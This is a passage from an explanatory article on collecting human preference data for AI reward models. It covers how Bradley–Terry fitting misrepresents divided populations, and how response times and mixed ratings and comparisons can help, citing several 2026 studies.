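The method can also fail because people want different things. Suppose 75% of users slightly prefer a short answer, with a utility difference of 1, while the other 25% badly need a long one, with a difference of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people in the larger group pick the short answer 73% of the time, and people in the smaller group almost never do. The short answer wins 55% of all comparisons. A single reward function fitted to these comparisons puts the short answer ahead by 0.2, yet the average user is better off with the long one by 0.5:

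0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5.

If every user instead preferred the short answer by 0.2, it would also win 55% of the time, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish the two populations. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this happens whenever the chance of a choice isn't proportional to the difference in utility. The probability curve flattens at the ends, so a very strong preference affects the chance of a choice little more than a fairly strong one does.

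Given unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. It tends to favour an answer that most people find acceptable over one that some love and others hate. It also depends on which alternatives are included, so adding several near-copies of one answer can change the rewards of the others. Many developers also discard information by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, so a 55% win counts the same as a unanimous one.

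Halpern and colleagues also report how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how decisively people choose. If each person makes one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best answer is worth, on average, at least about β/2 times as much as the answer the method chooses. With β at 10, that is a factor of five. When β is large, the worst-case ratio for the Bradley–Terry method is at least about twice this limit. The usual loss may be much smaller than in these worst cases, but the limit rises as people become more decisive, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

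### A second answer, or a stopwatch

Asking each person twice can reveal that tastes differ. In the example, a user's two answers to the same question match about half the time if every user prefers the short answer by 0.2 and errors are independent, but they match 70% of the time in the divided population. Halpern and colleagues describe studies showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the whole mix of tastes, given certain assumptions about how preferences depend on an answer's features.

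The developer still has to decide how to combine those tastes. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. A developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off could therefore use the product instead of the average.

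A developer who wants the average could also record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Without the times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry.

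In the example, users who badly need the long answer would take less than half as long to choose, on average, as users who slightly prefer the short one. The votes for the long answer would therefore tend to be quick. If everyone slightly preferred the short answer, votes for both would be equally slow. Echenique and colleagues estimate the average preference as

(1/n) Σ zᵢ w(tᵢ),

where zᵢ is 1 if person i picks one answer and −1 if they pick the other, tᵢ is the time they take, and w gives quick choices more weight. They prove that with enough data this approaches the true average, even if each person makes only one choice and stays anonymous.

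The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, which the method estimates from the response times. If some people are more cautious than others, their slow responses look like weak preferences.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and on 13,793 real ones, in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They compared each estimate with the average of the participants' individual preferences, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Choices alone already reached about 0.994, so adding response times could raise this only slightly, to 0.998.

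Nobody in this study judged a language model's answers. Someone who compares two long answers may spend most of the time reading, and the method would have to separate reading time from deciding time. Response times also don't solve the problem of the spelling mistake. People can reject an obvious spelling mistake at once but may need a while to notice dangerous advice, so response times could make the mistake look more serious than the advice.

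### Rating first, then comparing the best

Two methods from 2026 use ratings and comparisons together. One is SCoRa, from *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026). It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of average appeal, whose utility it learns from the data, so both kinds of judgment contribute to a single scale. White and colleagues' formula for calling a clip "good" has the same form.

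The model also shows why ratings are poor at separating the best items. Suppose the imaginary item has a utility of 0 and two excellent answers have utilities of 4 and 5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would approve of the two answers 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so it would take many ratings to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 73% of the time.

Fageot and colleagues tested the method only in simulations with 100 items. Mixing ratings and comparisons brought no gain when both took the same effort and every item mattered equally. They then made comparisons take more effort than ratings, gave more weight to errors about the best items, and collected the ratings first so that the method could concentrate the comparisons on items that had scored well.

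Mixing ratings and comparisons helped most in a simulation where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating and the items fell into five related groups. The match with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with both. The exact split hardly mattered, as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget. But the budget was so large that an equal split covered 50,000 ratings (500 per item) and 6,250 comparisons.

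*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) works with more realistic budgets. Its method picks a fixed number of items from a larger pool, such as the best 2 of 40. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating uses 1 unit of the budget, a comparison uses 2 or 3, and the total budget is 4 units per item. After each judgment, the method chooses the rating or comparison that should most reduce the expected errors around the cutoff per unit of budget. Near the end, it switches to judgments that could immediately change the selection.

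The method starts with ratings when each comparison uses 3 units of the budget, although it isn't instructed to. In the simulation with 40 items, it used most of the first half of the budget on ratings, which it spread almost evenly at first and then concentrated on promising items. In the second half, it gradually moved to comparisons between items near the cutoff.

Ratings show how good the items are on average, which comparisons can't, but raising every item's quality equally doesn't change which ones are best. Goldberger and Rudi therefore assigned no value to learning the average, so that their rule wouldn't select ratings for that reason.

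Each method's loss was the amount by which its chosen items fell short of the truly best ones. Across 24 simulated settings, using ratings alone gave a loss between 1.3 and 16 times that of the mixed method. When a comparison used 2 units of the budget, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method. When it used 3 units, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but only by 43% to 88% with the mixed method. Choosing the format adaptively also beat a fixed plan of using half the budget on ratings and then half on comparisons in 22 of the 24 settings, by up to 29%.

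The value of mixing therefore depends on how much more a comparison costs than a rating, and the trials with real people suggest that the difference is often modest. On average, a comparison took 1.4 times as long as a rating for Hui and Berberich's workers, 1.6 times for White's participants, and less time than a rating for Carterette's assessors. All of these ratios are below 2, the cost ratio at which ratings added little in Goldberger and Rudi's simulations. Their result also assumes that ratings are correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, and a developer would have to estimate both figures. When the simulated judges were much more accurate than assumed, the method switched to comparisons too early, and its loss was up to 74% higher than with the right figures.
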